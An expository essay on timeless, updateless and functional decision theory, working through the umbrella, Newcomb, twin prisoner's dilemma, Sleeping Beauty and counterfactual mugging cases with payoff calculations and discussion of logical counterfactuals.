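# Timeless and Updateless Decision Theory, the Choice of Policies, and the Foundations of Probability

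## Acts, policies and probabilities: the background

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when it is unsure what its choice will bring. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Wei Dai developed two proposals in this field, timeless decision theory and updateless decision theory, around 2009 and 2010, largely on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning. On both theories, an agent settles what its decision procedure does in every situation where something consults that procedure, rather than choosing a single act at a single moment. We call this the *policy-level view*.

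Some defenders add a second thesis, the *priority claim*, that choosing policies is more basic than probability. On the usual view, an agent first works out how likely things are and then acts on the answer. If the priority claim is right, the rules for revising beliefs hold only because of facts about which policies are best, and on the boldest version the same is true of the beliefs themselves. Most of the argument over both theses relies on small invented cases, and a simple example about an umbrella introduces nearly all the terms needed to describe them.

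### An umbrella and a forecast

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the orthodox rule is to prefer the option with the greatest expected value. An outcome's *utility* is a number that represents how much the agent values it. The *expected utility* of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

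Suppose that carrying an umbrella costs a commuter 2 units of utility, rain or shine, and that a soaking costs her 10. Leaving the umbrella at home then has an expected utility of −10 times the probability of rain, so she should carry it whenever that probability is above 0.2. She also hears a forecast each morning, and she knows its record. Out of 100 mornings she expects the following:

| | Rain | No rain |
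|---|---|---|
| Forecast of rain | 30 | 10 |
| Forecast of dry weather | 6 | 54 |

Before she turns on the radio, her probability of rain, or *prior*, is 0.36. Rain is forecast on 40 mornings in 100, and 30 of those are wet, so hearing that forecast raises her probability to 0.75. Dry weather is forecast on the other 60, and 6 of those are wet, so hearing that forecast lowers it to 0.1. These new probabilities are her *posteriors*. The rule that takes her from prior to posterior is *conditionalization*, also called Bayesian updating. It says that when she learns E and nothing more, her new probability for A should be her old probability of A given E, which is P(A and E) divided by P(E). Carrying (−2) is better than leaving (−7.5) after a forecast of rain, but worse than leaving (−1) after a forecast of dry weather.

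She could also decide the night before. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an act to every observation she might have. With two forecasts and two acts, there are four policies, and she can score each one using only the prior.

| Policy | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Carry only on a forecast of rain | 0.40 × (−2) + 0.06 × (−10) | −1.4 |
| Always carry | 1.00 × (−2) | −2.0 |
| Never carry | 0.36 × (−10) | −3.6 |
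| Carry only on a forecast of dry weather | 0.60 × (−2) + 0.30 × (−10) | −4.2 |

The best policy by the prior (the *ex ante optimal* one) has her do what she would have done by updating first. This is because each policy's value is the sum of two parts, one for the 40 mornings and one for the 60, and what she does on one kind of morning doesn't affect how the other kind turns out. She can therefore improve each part while ignoring the other, which is all that updating amounts to here. In cases where the best policy conflicts with updating, the parts can't be separated this way, because what happens to the agent after one observation depends on what she would have done after another.

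### Effects and news

The umbrella case is simple because carrying an umbrella neither causes rain nor, for someone who has already heard the forecast, gives any evidence of it. Often, though, an act is evidence of something it does not cause, and decision theorists disagree about how to choose in such cases. Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news to learn she had chosen.

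Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, uses an example about chewing gum to distinguish causal from evidential decision theory. Of people who chew gum, 90% die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10% of those who don't. A second study then finds a gene that causes both the abscesses and a taste for gum. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of abstainers die. Among non-carriers, the figures are 8% and 11%. Gum protects both groups, so a causal decision theorist chews it. But a friend who heard of the decision would be alarmed, because it suggests that the chewer has the gene. An evidential decision theorist, who chooses the act that would be the best news, therefore seems bound to abstain.

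Although CDT and EDT differ, followers of both pick the best act for the current moment, judged by their posterior probabilities, as LessWrong's entry on updateless decision theory points out. Theories of this kind are called *updateful*.

### Why one answer covers many situations

The case for looking beyond the current moment starts from the fact that a procedure gives the same output wherever it is run on the same input. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asks the reader to take the place of a decision algorithm, a program S that receives an input X (all its memories and sensory data) and must return an output. If S returns Y rather than some other output Z, the most immediate consequence is that every program that calls S with the input X receives Y. A predictor that runs S to forecast the agent gets Y, and a copy of the agent in another room with the same memories does Y.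 Dai extends the point to programs that never call S but contain a different routine S′ that always gives the same outputs. No signal passes between these places, but what S returns on X is the same in all of them. An agent who counts all of this among the consequences of her choice is deciding for every situation in which S or an equivalent routine receives X.

An ordinary person can be a predictor. In the LessWrong entry, Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him if he steals from her. Once Bob has stolen something small, revenge would only add to her loss, so a causal decision theorist would let it go. But Bob would not have stolen from someone he knew to be vengeful. Suppose Alice loses 5 from a theft and another 10 from taking revenge, and Bob robs forgiving people half the time but vengeful people only 1% of the time. The forgiving policy then has an expected loss of 0.5 × 5 = 2.5,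 and the vengeful policy 0.01 × 15 = 0.15. The umbrella reasoning fails here because the chance of a theft depends on what Alice would do after one. A critic can accept the arithmetic but reply that it only shows what sort of person it is better for Alice to be, not whether beating Bob after a theft is rational.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) identifies two ideas that this way of thinking needs: policy selection and the *logical counterfactual*, in which one supposes that a fixed computation gives a different output from the one it actually gives. Logical counterfactuals are much harder to make precise than policy selection. S returns only one output on X, so to compare Y with Z the agent has to reason about what would follow from a mathematical falsehood. Dai did not solve this problem. His algorithm relies on a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that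 somehow supplies beliefs about the consequences of each output, and he calls handling such uncertainty an open problem.

According to the slogan on the LessWrong wiki, a follower of timeless decision theory (TDT) chooses as if she were determining the output of the abstract computation she carries out. She does this after updating on what she has seen, whereas a follower of updateless decision theory (UDT) does not update and chooses using her prior probabilities.

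### What probabilism covers, and what it leaves out

The claim that policies are more basic than probability makes sense only given some account of why anyone should have probabilities. Philosophers call the strength of a belief a *credence*. *Probabilism* is the thesis that a rational agent's credences obey the axioms of probability. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism*, contradictions get credence 0, tautologies get 1, and everything else lies between. When A and B exclude each other, the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in A and in B. Someone who is more confident that a die will land on six than that it will land on an even number violates the axioms, because six is even.

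Four arguments usually stand behind the thesis:

- *Dutch books.* An agent whose credences break the axioms will accept a set of bets, each fair by her own lights, that together lose money however things turn out.
- *Cox's theorem.* The physicist Richard Cox argued in 1946 that any numerical measure of plausibility meeting a few conditions of consistency is a probability measure, give or take a change of scale.
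- *Representation theorems.* If an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, she chooses as if she were maximizing expected utility by some probability function.
- *Accuracy.* For any credences that break the axioms, there are others that lie closer to the truth whatever the world is like.

Dutch books and representation theorems derive probabilities from choices, while the accuracy argument starts from the aim of believing what is true. Anyone who finds the accuracy argument the best of the four therefore has a reason to resist the priority claim. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, doubts that an inconsistency in someone's preferences has much to do with that aim. He also works out an alternative to the priority claim by building decision theory in the opposite order. He starts with a basic preference for acts that do better than their rivals however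 things turn out, then adds conditions under which an agent should be indifferent. The resulting theory recovers all the decisions of the classical one, and he recommends it especially to those who think that probability comes before preference.

Probabilism governs credences at one time. Conditionalization is a further thesis about how credences should change, and a person can satisfy probabilism while violating it. The Stanford entry gives the example of someone who assigns 1/6 to each face of a die and then learns that it landed on one or two. If she moves to 1/3 for one and 2/3 for two, her credences satisfy the probability axioms before and after, but the change is still a mistake because nothing she learned favoured two over one.

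Economists mainly explain why that is a mistake in terms of plans. *Dynamic consistency* requires that an agent who has updated still wants to carry out the choices she would have made in advance for the situation she is now in. Hanany and Klibanoff call it the primary justification for Bayesian updating. Ghirardato's *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world* (2002) derives expected utility and Bayesian updating together from axioms among which dynamic consistency is central. Weinstein (2010) proves that in his setting dynamic consistency amounts to the absence of Dutch books, and that an agent who rarely departs from Bayes' rule is exposed only to small ones.

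This justification supports updating because the updated agent will stick to the best plan, so where updating leads her *away* from that plan, the same reasoning counts against it. A defender of updating would then need a different argument. She could appeal to the arguments for conditionalization from expected accuracy, which don't involve bets or plans for action.

### Three strengths of the priority claim

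Defenders of the priority claim do not all mean the same thing by it. It comes in three strengths:

1. Updating is justified only where it agrees with the best policy.
2. Right action can be fixed even where self-locating probabilities are in dispute.
3. Even the prior is a measure of caring, and not of belief.

The first turns the point about dynamic consistency into a principle. According to an entry on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, choosing by policy and choosing after updating give the same results in normal problems but can differ in some problems that involve a predictor. AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, specifies more exactly when the textbook method of computing a posterior and then maximizing works. It works for a player who has only one move, or who has many moves and forgets nothing. It can fail when the player can return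 to the same state of information without knowing it, or when the game contains what he calls "telepathic robots", machines whose behaviour depends on the player's strategy whether or not she has yet acted on it.

The second strength concerns *self-locating belief*, which is belief about who, where or when one is, rather than what the world is like. The standard puzzle is Sleeping Beauty. Researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice, and between the two wakings they give her a drug that erases her memory of the first. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads? Some philosophers answer 1/2, because the coin is fair. Others answer 1/3, because over many repetitions a third of the wakings would follow heads.

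*Probabilities are not the right concept* (Matolcsi, 2026) asks what Beauty should do. Suppose that at every waking she may take a bet that pays her $2 on heads and costs her $1 on tails. Judged before the experiment, always accepting gains her $2 with probability 1/2 and loses her $2 with probability 1/2, because on tails she loses the bet twice. The average is zero, so she should accept if the bet pays more than $2 on heads and refuse if it pays less. This calculation uses only the coin's chance of landing heads, which both camps accept. Armstrong's *Anthropic Decision Theory* develops the approach into a general treatment of such puzzles, which he describes as the anthropic version of UDT ("anthropic" here means concerning one's own place among observers).

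The method settles the act only once it is clear what Beauty wants, as Matolcsi's next variation shows. Let the prize be a piece of chocolate. At each waking she can choose to receive it if the coin landed heads, or if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below p. If two chocolates, each eaten and forgotten, are worth twice as much to her as one, she is indifferent at p = 1/3. If having the same experience twice is worth no more than having it once, she compares a chance of 1/2 with the chance of eating at least one chocolate. She is then indifferent when ½p + ½(1 − (1 − p)²) = ½, which gives p ≈ 0.382. The number that looked like her probability for heads therefore depends on how she values repeated pleasures. Matolcsi concludes that probabilities remain a useful abstraction for everyday matters like rain and umbrellas, but that for puzzles of this sort one should decline to give a number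 and ask which bet or act is at stake.

Dai (2009), in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, lists four things that the weights on possible worlds might mean. Perhaps only one world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one. Perhaps all are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one the agent is in. Perhaps some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each one is. Or perhaps all are real, and the weights are how much the agent cares about each. Dai objects that the weights are arbitrary on every reading, because a prior held before any observation ought to express total ignorance, yet any definite assignment of numbers already contains some information. He leans towards the fourth reading because people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

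Expected utility multiplies weights by utilities, and only the product affects what an agent does. Doubling the commuter's weight on rainy mornings and halving the utilities at stake on them leaves the expected utility of all four policies unchanged. Dai's more general version of UDT doesn't separate weights from utilities. It uses a single utility function over complete histories of all the worlds at once.

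A commenter on Dai's post worried that if the weights only express how much we care, we could put them all on worlds where everything turns out well. Someone replied in the thread that nobody actually cares only about such worlds, and that anyone who would still decline to spend their savings on lottery tickets already cares more about simple, lawful worlds. That seems right as a description of people, but it doesn't explain why someone with odder concerns would be making a mistake. If the weights are read as beliefs, we can at least argue that she is wrong about the world.

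Accepting one of the three doesn't commit anyone to the next. A person could accept the first for coin tosses and forecasts and still reject the second. She might hold that when several copies of an agent each care only about themselves, nobody can work out what a policy is worth to one of them without first deciding how likely he is to be each copy. Nor does the second lead to the third. In the calculation for Beauty's bets, the coin's 1/2 is an ordinary belief about an ordinary coin. AlephNeil, for example, accepts UDT as the right way to act, but also argues that once the player's strategy is fixed, questions about self-locating probability have definite answers (1/3 for each of Beauty's possible wakings). The third can also stand without the first. Dai says that even setting aside the cases where updating goes wrong, there is still reason to read the weights as caring.

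The third strength is partly meant to remove a difficulty with the first two, which is that ranking policies requires weights. In *Coherent Care*, Demski (2026), who argues for UDT, counts this as a disadvantage of the theory, since followers of CDT and EDT need only their present beliefs and a set of options, while a follower of UDT also needs a prior. On the first two strengths, then, policies come before *updated* probabilities but depend on prior ones. Choice comes before both kinds of probability only on the third.

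### Who proposed what, and when

Some of these ideas circulated before they had names. The Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* lists a March 2006 mailing list message from Dai, which he later called a "proto-UDT", and a May 2007 blog post in which the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported similar ideas from Joshua Von Korff. On 19 March 2009 Vladimir Nesov posted *Counterfactual Mugging*, the case that did most to contrast choosing by the prior with choosing after updating. Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* followed on 13 August. He explained that he wrote it because Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish his timeless theory soon. The updateless theory was therefore made public before the paper on the timeless theory that had prompted it. In February 2010 Dai revised his proposal from version 1.0 to 1.1, in which the agent picks a whole policy instead of the output for one input.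 Yudkowsky's paper *Timeless Decision Theory* also appeared in 2010, though the timeline gives no month. In October 2017 he and Nate Soares presented its successor, functional decision theory (FDT), whose followers ask which output of their own decision function would yield the best outcome.

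## Newcomb's problem and the identical twins: choosing the output of a computation

The theories of Yudkowsky and Dai grew out of a dispute over Newcomb's problem. The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. The argument that followed split decision theorists into causal and evidential camps.

### Two boxes and a predictor

An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take box B alone or take both. A predictor who gets such cases right 99% of the time has already predicted her choice and left. He put the $1,000,000 in box B if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both.

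Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, work out the value of each option in the two ways that divide the field, treating dollars as units of utility:

| | Take only box B | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction varies with the choice | 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 |
| The prediction stays fixed, and box B is full with probability p | 1,000,000p | 1,000,000p + 1,000 |

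An evidential decision theorist lets the prediction vary with her choice, because choosing one box would be excellent evidence that the million is there. By her method, one box is better whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. A causal decision theorist holds the prediction fixed, because nothing she does now can alter what is in the box. By her method, taking both boxes gets her exactly $1,000 more, whether or not the million is there.

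Yudkowsky illustrates the causal side of the argument by imagining that box B has no back, and that a friend behind it can see inside but can't signal to the agent. If the friend sees a million dollars, the agent will leave with $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking only box B. If the friend sees nothing, the agent will leave with $1,000 by taking both boxes and nothing by taking only box B.

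Yet the people who take one box end up rich. Causal decision theorists usually explain this by saying that the predictor pays people to be irrational, much as an eccentric might pay people to believe that the sky is green. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this would be true if the predictor paid only people who follow a particular rule, such as always picking the option that comes first in the alphabet. Newcomb's predictor cares only about what the agent decides, not how she decides it. That answers the comparison with the green sky, but a causal decision theorist can agree that it pays to be a predictable one-boxer and still hold that, once the predictor has gone, leaving $1,000 behind is a mistake.

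Yudkowsky also criticizes the forecasts that a causal decision theorist relies on while she is deciding. Suppose box B was full in 63 of the last 100 games, so she sets p at 0.63. A third button takes both boxes and also places a $100 bet that pays back $500 if box B is full. She calculates that the bet returns $315 on average, so she presses the button. But the predictor foresaw that she would take both boxes, so box B is almost certainly empty and she loses her $100. She can avoid this by working out in advance that she will take both boxes and lowering p to match. If she then decided to take one box, she would have to raise p again. She is comparing the options using probabilities other than the ones she would expect to hold if she took them.

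### The same problem with a twin

Some readers find the predictor too contrived to take seriously, so it helps to replace him with a second player. Soares and Fallenstein describe a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic agents. They play once, without communicating, and each knows that the other is identical. Each cares only about her own payoff:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
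|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

A follower of CDT assigns probability p to her twin cooperating and holds it fixed, since her act has no effect on what happens in the other room. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1. She defects, her twin defects for the same reason, and each gets 1, when each would have gotten 2 if both had cooperated. In her calculation, she gives weight to outcomes in which one twin cooperates and the other defects, which she knows to be impossible.

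The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem. Yudkowsky and Soares make the match exact by changing the payoffs, so that the agent gets $1,000,000 if her twin cooperates, plus $1,000 if she defects. But nobody in the twin case pays anyone to be irrational, so the complaint about bribery does not apply.

A follower of CDT also chooses differently depending on timing, which is hard to defend. Soares and Fallenstein suppose that she can rewrite her own decision procedure before someone copies her. She will rewrite it to cooperate, because the change will cause both copies to cooperate and give her a payoff of 2 instead of 1. If she gets the same opportunity just after the copying, she will turn it down, though her preferences are the same and her twin faces the same choice. Soares and Fallenstein accept that an outside programmer who could alter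 just one of the copies after the copying should make it defect. Their argument for cooperating applies to a choice that the shared procedure itself makes.

### A node for the unknown answer

Yudkowsky builds TDT from the diagrams that causal decision theorists already use. In a *causal network*, each node stands for a variable, and arrows run from causes to effects. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's version, an agent evaluates an act by *intervening* on its node. She cuts the arrows leading into the node, sets its value, and recalculates only the nodes downstream. The prediction in Newcomb's problem isn't downstream of the act, so the intervention doesn't change it.

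According to Yudkowsky, ordinary causal networks leave something out even when nobody is making a choice. Suppose two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to multiply 678 by 987. An observer has inspected both, transistor by transistor, but has not worked out the product. She knows only that it is either 669,186 or 669,168, and thinks these equally likely. In an ordinary causal network, two events that don't influence each other become independent once we know the full state of their causes, so she would have to give a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to both screens showing 669,186. The right figure is 0.5, because the screens will agree. She is still unsure of the product, and both screens depend on it. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the unknown product, with an arrow to each screen.

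He means that uncertainty about a computation behaves like uncertainty about a common cause, and that a network should represent it in the same way. He doesn't mean that the product is a physical object that acts on the transistors. He also distinguishes an algorithm such as multiplication, which gives different outputs for different inputs, from a computation such as 678 × 987, which has only one output.

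In TDT, the agent's own decision becomes a node of this kind. Yudkowsky describes the procedure only informally in the 2010 paper, but an earlier summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, makes the order of the steps clear:

1. Draw a causal network that includes nodes for the unknown outputs of known computations. One of these nodes stands for the output of the computation that the agent is now carrying out.
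2. Condition on the known starting state of that computation. This screens off whatever made the agent the way she is, such as her genes or upbringing, so that her choice brings no further news about them.
3. For each output she could return, intervene on the output node and set it to that value. Her own act follows, and so does every copy, simulation or prediction that depends on the node.
4. Work out the expected utility in each altered network, and return the output with the highest.

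In symbols, the agent returns the A that maximizes the sum, over all outcomes O, of

U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe).

The boxed arrow means "would, under the intervention, lead to", and the words after the bar stand for what the agent takes as given. The formula is close to the one for CDT, except that a follower of TDT intervenes on the result of the computation that produces the act, rather than on the physical act itself.

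### Three problems, one procedure

For Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky supposes that the agent, Andy, is a human mind running on a computer. The predictor copies Andy at 7 a.m., runs the copy through the whole experiment, and fills box B according to what the copy chooses. The real Andy chooses at 8 a.m. A single node stands for the output of Andy's decision computation, with one arrow to the simulated choice and another to the real one. If the output is "one box", the simulated Andy takes one box, the predictor puts in the million, and the real Andy collects it. If the output is "both boxes", he gets $1,000, so he returns "one box". When the predictor only approximates Andy's reasoning, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from Andy's output to the prediction and attaches a probability to it. With 99% accuracy, the expected payoffs are the same as before, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. Yudkowsky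 admits that this treatment of imperfect predictors is rather ad hoc.

The identical twins problem is even simpler. One node has arrows to both players' acts, so the agent compares a payoff of 2 for joint cooperation with 1 for joint defection, and cooperates.

An evidential decision theorist would reach the same two verdicts without any new nodes. The theories disagree on Solomon's problem, a family of cases that includes the chewing-gum example and is named after a version about King Solomon. In Yudkowsky's network for the chewing-gum example, the gene affects a person's risk of an abscess and which decision computation she carries out. It has no arrow into the output of any computation, because no gene can alter what a given computation returns. Setting her output to "chew" therefore doesn't change the probability, g, that she has the gene. Chewing lowers her risk of death by 10 percentage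 points if she has the gene and by 3 if she doesn't. On average it lowers the risk by 3 + 7g points, so she chews, as a follower of CDT would.

The better-known version is the *smoking lesion*, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, and smoking is harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares make smoking worth $1,000 and escaping cancer worth $1,000,000. Cancer develops in 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of those without it. If smoking is a sure sign of the lesion, the evidential expected values are the same as in Newcomb's problem, $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, so a simple evidential decision theorist refrains. Someone who intervenes on her output assigns cancer the same probability whether or not she smokes, so she smokes for the extra $1,000.

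Nozick asked one-boxers to explain why they turn down a sure gain in Newcomb's problem but not in cases like this one. Yudkowsky answers that the prediction depends on what the agent's computation returns, while the gene does not. Even a causal decision theorist would bind herself to take one box if she could do so before the predictor examined her, but she would see no point in binding herself to give up gum.

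The smoking lesion is weak evidence against EDT. Ellery Eells argued that an evidential decision theorist who knows her own desires well enough has no reason to refrain from smoking. And nobody would smoke in a population of evidential decision theorists, so they would have no correlation to worry about. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

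A case about blackmail gives better evidence against evidential decision theory. An agent has heard that her house may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether it does and predicts whether she would pay him $1,000 if he asked for it by letter. He sends the letter only if the house is sound and she will pay, or the house has termites and she won't. Once she has the letter, paying would prove that the house is sound, so an evidential decision theorist pays, however well she knows herself. But paying has no effect on whether the house has termites, so followers of CDT and FDT refuse.

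The agent's own act, her twin's act and the predictor's simulation all depend on the output node, which gives the policy-level view a definite form. A single choice covers every situation that differs only in ways the agent's reasoning ignores. Yudkowsky imagines a predictor who simulates Andy in a million rooms with walls of every colour but green, and finds that 999 in 1,000 of the simulated Andys take one box. The predictor can then be confident that the real Andy, in a green room, will also take one box, as long as Andy doesn't know that the green room is the real one.

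### Causal, evidential and functional versions

Dai's theory doesn't use surgery on a network. In an exchange with Yudkowsky, he described TDT as a "causal" theory and his own as an "evidential" one. For each strategy T, Dai's agent provisionally adopts the axiom that her own program S is logically equivalent to T. She then recalculates her beliefs, including those about mathematics, and her expected utility. Dai thought this was simpler and asked what the causal approach added. One answer was that it lets an agent screen off causes, and so distinguish outcomes that depend on her decision from those that are merely correlated with it. Another participant tentatively suggested that the difference between the two approaches might disappear in an updateless theory.

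FDT stays on the causal side. Yudkowsky and Soares keep the central move of TDT, the intervention on the output of a computation, and state it as an explicit rule. Their versions of CDT and FDT can be set side by side:

- CDT: choose the a that maximizes E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)
- FDT: choose the a that maximizes E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here V is the agent's utility, E is its expected value, x is what she has observed, and "do" marks an intervention. P is her beliefs, and G is a graph of what depends on what. ACT is her physical act, while FDT(P, G, x) is the output of her decision function on these inputs.

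The graph G includes more than causes. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of two physical systems *subjunctively depends* on a function when both compute it. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo are doing the same sum, their answers depend on the same function. This isn't true of their colours, even if both happen to be pink, and buying a green calculator in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

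The more important change is that the FDT agent does not condition on her observation x. A follower of TDT conditions on what she has seen, as a follower of CDT does. In FDT, the observation only determines which node the agent intervenes on, the one for her output given x or the one for her output given something else. Yudkowsky and Soares add in a footnote that they would prefer her to choose among whole policies, though this makes no difference to the problems in their paper. Giving up conditioning on observations brings FDT closer to Dai's theory, but also opens it to objections that William MacAskill and Wolfgang Schwarz later raised.

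### Supposing that a function returns something else

All of these calculations rely on logical counterfactuals. If Andy's computation in fact returns "one box", then supposing that it returns "both boxes" creates a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction in ordinary logic, so we can't use ordinary logic to work out what would have happened.

Soares and Fallenstein show how this can lead to bad advice. They describe a procedure that looks for an agent's best option by searching for proofs of sentences like "if the agent chooses this, the outcome will be that", starting with the best outcome. Suppose the options High, Medium and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and the agent is a trivial program that always outputs Low. We can prove that this program doesn't output Medium. In standard logic a conditional with a false first half is true, so we can also prove "if it outputs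 Medium, the outcome is worth 3". If the search reaches Medium before High, it will name Medium as the best option.

The problem doesn't arise when the procedure evaluates itself. If it proved that it wouldn't choose some option, it would choose that option, which would make the proof wrong, so no such proof exists as long as the mathematics is consistent. But the procedure still has to determine whether a proof exists, which no real program can always do. It can also recommend an option only when the outcome can be proved, which is a serious restriction wherever chance plays a part.

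Yudkowsky's own defence is that some impossibilities are worse than others. In the twin case, a causal decision theorist imagines that she defects while her twin cooperates, although she already knows this can't happen. A follower of TDT imagines that both defect. That is also impossible if her computation returns "cooperate", but she doesn't know this until she finishes the computation. This explains how she can deliberate at all, but it helps less once she knows herself well. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a follower of FDT is almost certain beforehand that she will take one box. When she considers taking both, she supposes something she is nearly sure is impossible, and she has to rely on her graph to infer that box B would then probably be empty.

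Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how the agent gets the graph. They would have liked to define an operation that takes any mathematical sentence and revises the agent's beliefs as if it were true. They say it isn't clear how to do that, so they assume the graph is given, as causal decision theorists assume a causal graph. They acknowledge that their assumption is less safe, because Pearl explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, and nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

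They also consider a way around it. The agent could ask what would happen if she used a different decision function, which is at least possible. But in Newcomb's problem, the predictor studied the function she actually has. For his forecast to change, she has to suppose that people who study her actual function expect it to behave differently, and this brings back the supposition she wanted to avoid.

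Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if a conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is a contradiction. People also manage fairly well at thinking about how others predict them. And an agent only needs to answer narrow questions, such as how this predictor's forecast would differ if her output did, which doesn't require a general theory of impossible suppositions.

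All of that is good evidence that people can do something of the kind, but it doesn't show what makes one answer right and another wrong. A theory of rational choice needs to explain that when the answer isn't obvious. Soares and Fallenstein favour the same general approach, but they doubted whether questions about how a logical falsehood affects other facts were even meaningful. There is hardly any room for disagreement about what would follow in the case of exact twins, so the verdict there is more secure than the general theory behind it.

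A decision theory can also account for predictors without using logical counterfactuals. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, agrees that CDT gives the wrong advice in Newcomb's problem but thinks that decision theory should still track causal dependence. Barnett proposes a causal theory in which the agent chooses a policy, because predictors and simulators respond to how she would act in a given situation. Barnett then has to explain what a policy is and where in time it is located, if it is to affect a prediction made last week.

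### When two processes run the same function

Even with a satisfactory account of these suppositions, the agent would still need to know which parts of the world depend on her output. Soares and Fallenstein ask how she could recognize her own algorithm in an opponent whose programmers wrote it in another language or deliberately disguised it. Exact copies are also the easy case. An opponent who makes the same choice as she does 80% of the time, and the opposite choice otherwise, clearly depends on her algorithm without running it. Someone who has only a rough model of how she thinks also depends on it, though more loosely.

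Yudkowsky treats two computations as one node if we can prove that they return the same answer, however differently they work. He recalls the story of Carl Friedrich Gauss, who as a schoolboy saw at once that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050. The slow method his teacher had in mind would have given the same result. For computations that are merely similar, Yudkowsky relies on judgement. In the chewing-gum case, he treats "should Mary chew gum?" and "should Norman chew gum?" as in a sense the same computation, at the appropriate level of abstraction.

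The choice of level can change what an agent ought to do. Suppose that an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma above matches her choice with probability m, whichever she chooses. Cooperating is then worth 2m and defecting 3 − 2m, so she should cooperate only if m is above 0.75. Against an opponent who matches her 90% of the time, she gets 1.8 by cooperating and 1.2 by defecting, and Soares and Fallenstein think it prudent to cooperate. At 70%, the figures are 1.4 and 1.6, so she should defect. On Yudkowsky's approach, only matching that depends on her output counts. If two people tend to choose alike merely because they had similar upbringings, she should hold the other's choice fixed, as she does with the gene. In most real encounters, the resemblance probably has both sources, and neither TDT nor FDT includes a method for separating them.

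An agent can also do worse by following TDT even when everyone can see how everyone else decides. A participant in the discussion of *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* described a game in which the reader submits a program to play a prisoner's dilemma against programs that follow TDT and know what the reader has submitted. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each TDT program is equally likely to meet another TDT program or the reader's program. If the reader submits a program that follows CDT, the TDT programs still do better by cooperating, since they average 2.5 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. The reader's program defects and gets 6, whereas a TDT program in its place would have gotten 5.

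Yudkowsky replied that one could exclude this problem from the class he had designed TDT for. In that class, other parties respond only to what an agent decides, whereas here they respond to how her decision depends on theirs. The restriction is reasonable but hard to state exactly. Yudkowsky and Soares later similarly claimed that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in all "fair" problems, but conceded that they had no satisfactory definition of fairness.

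### What an intervention cannot undo

A follower of TDT takes what she has observed as given, and sometimes this does no harm. In a case due to the philosopher Derek Parfit, a hitchhiker is dying in the desert. A driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy will take her to town only if she is going to pay him $1,000 when they arrive. Once in town, a follower of CDT or EDT sees nothing to gain by paying. The driver can tell this in advance, so he leaves her in the desert. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* lists this as a case that TDT solves. Even in town, the hitchhiker can reason that if her computation returned "refuse", the driver would not have picked her up. Her rescue depends on her output, so by intervening on the output she can suppose that she was not rescued, even though she has seen that she was.

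She can't do this with a coin toss, because it doesn't depend on anything she computes. Once she has seen the coin land tails, it stays tails under every intervention, so the calculation leaves out anything her way of deciding would have earned her on heads. Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging involves such a coin toss.

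## Counterfactual mugging: choosing without updating

In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, a predictor named Omega tells an agent that he has just tossed a fair coin and it landed tails. He had decided to ask her for $100 if that happened. On heads he would have given her $10,000, but only if she would have paid the $100 on tails. Omega is honest and can work out what she would do even in situations that never arise. She had never heard of the arrangement, and she will not meet him again. Should she pay?

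| | Value before the toss | Result on heads | Result on tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = 4,950 | 10,000 | −100 |
| Refuse on tails | 0 | 0 | 0 |

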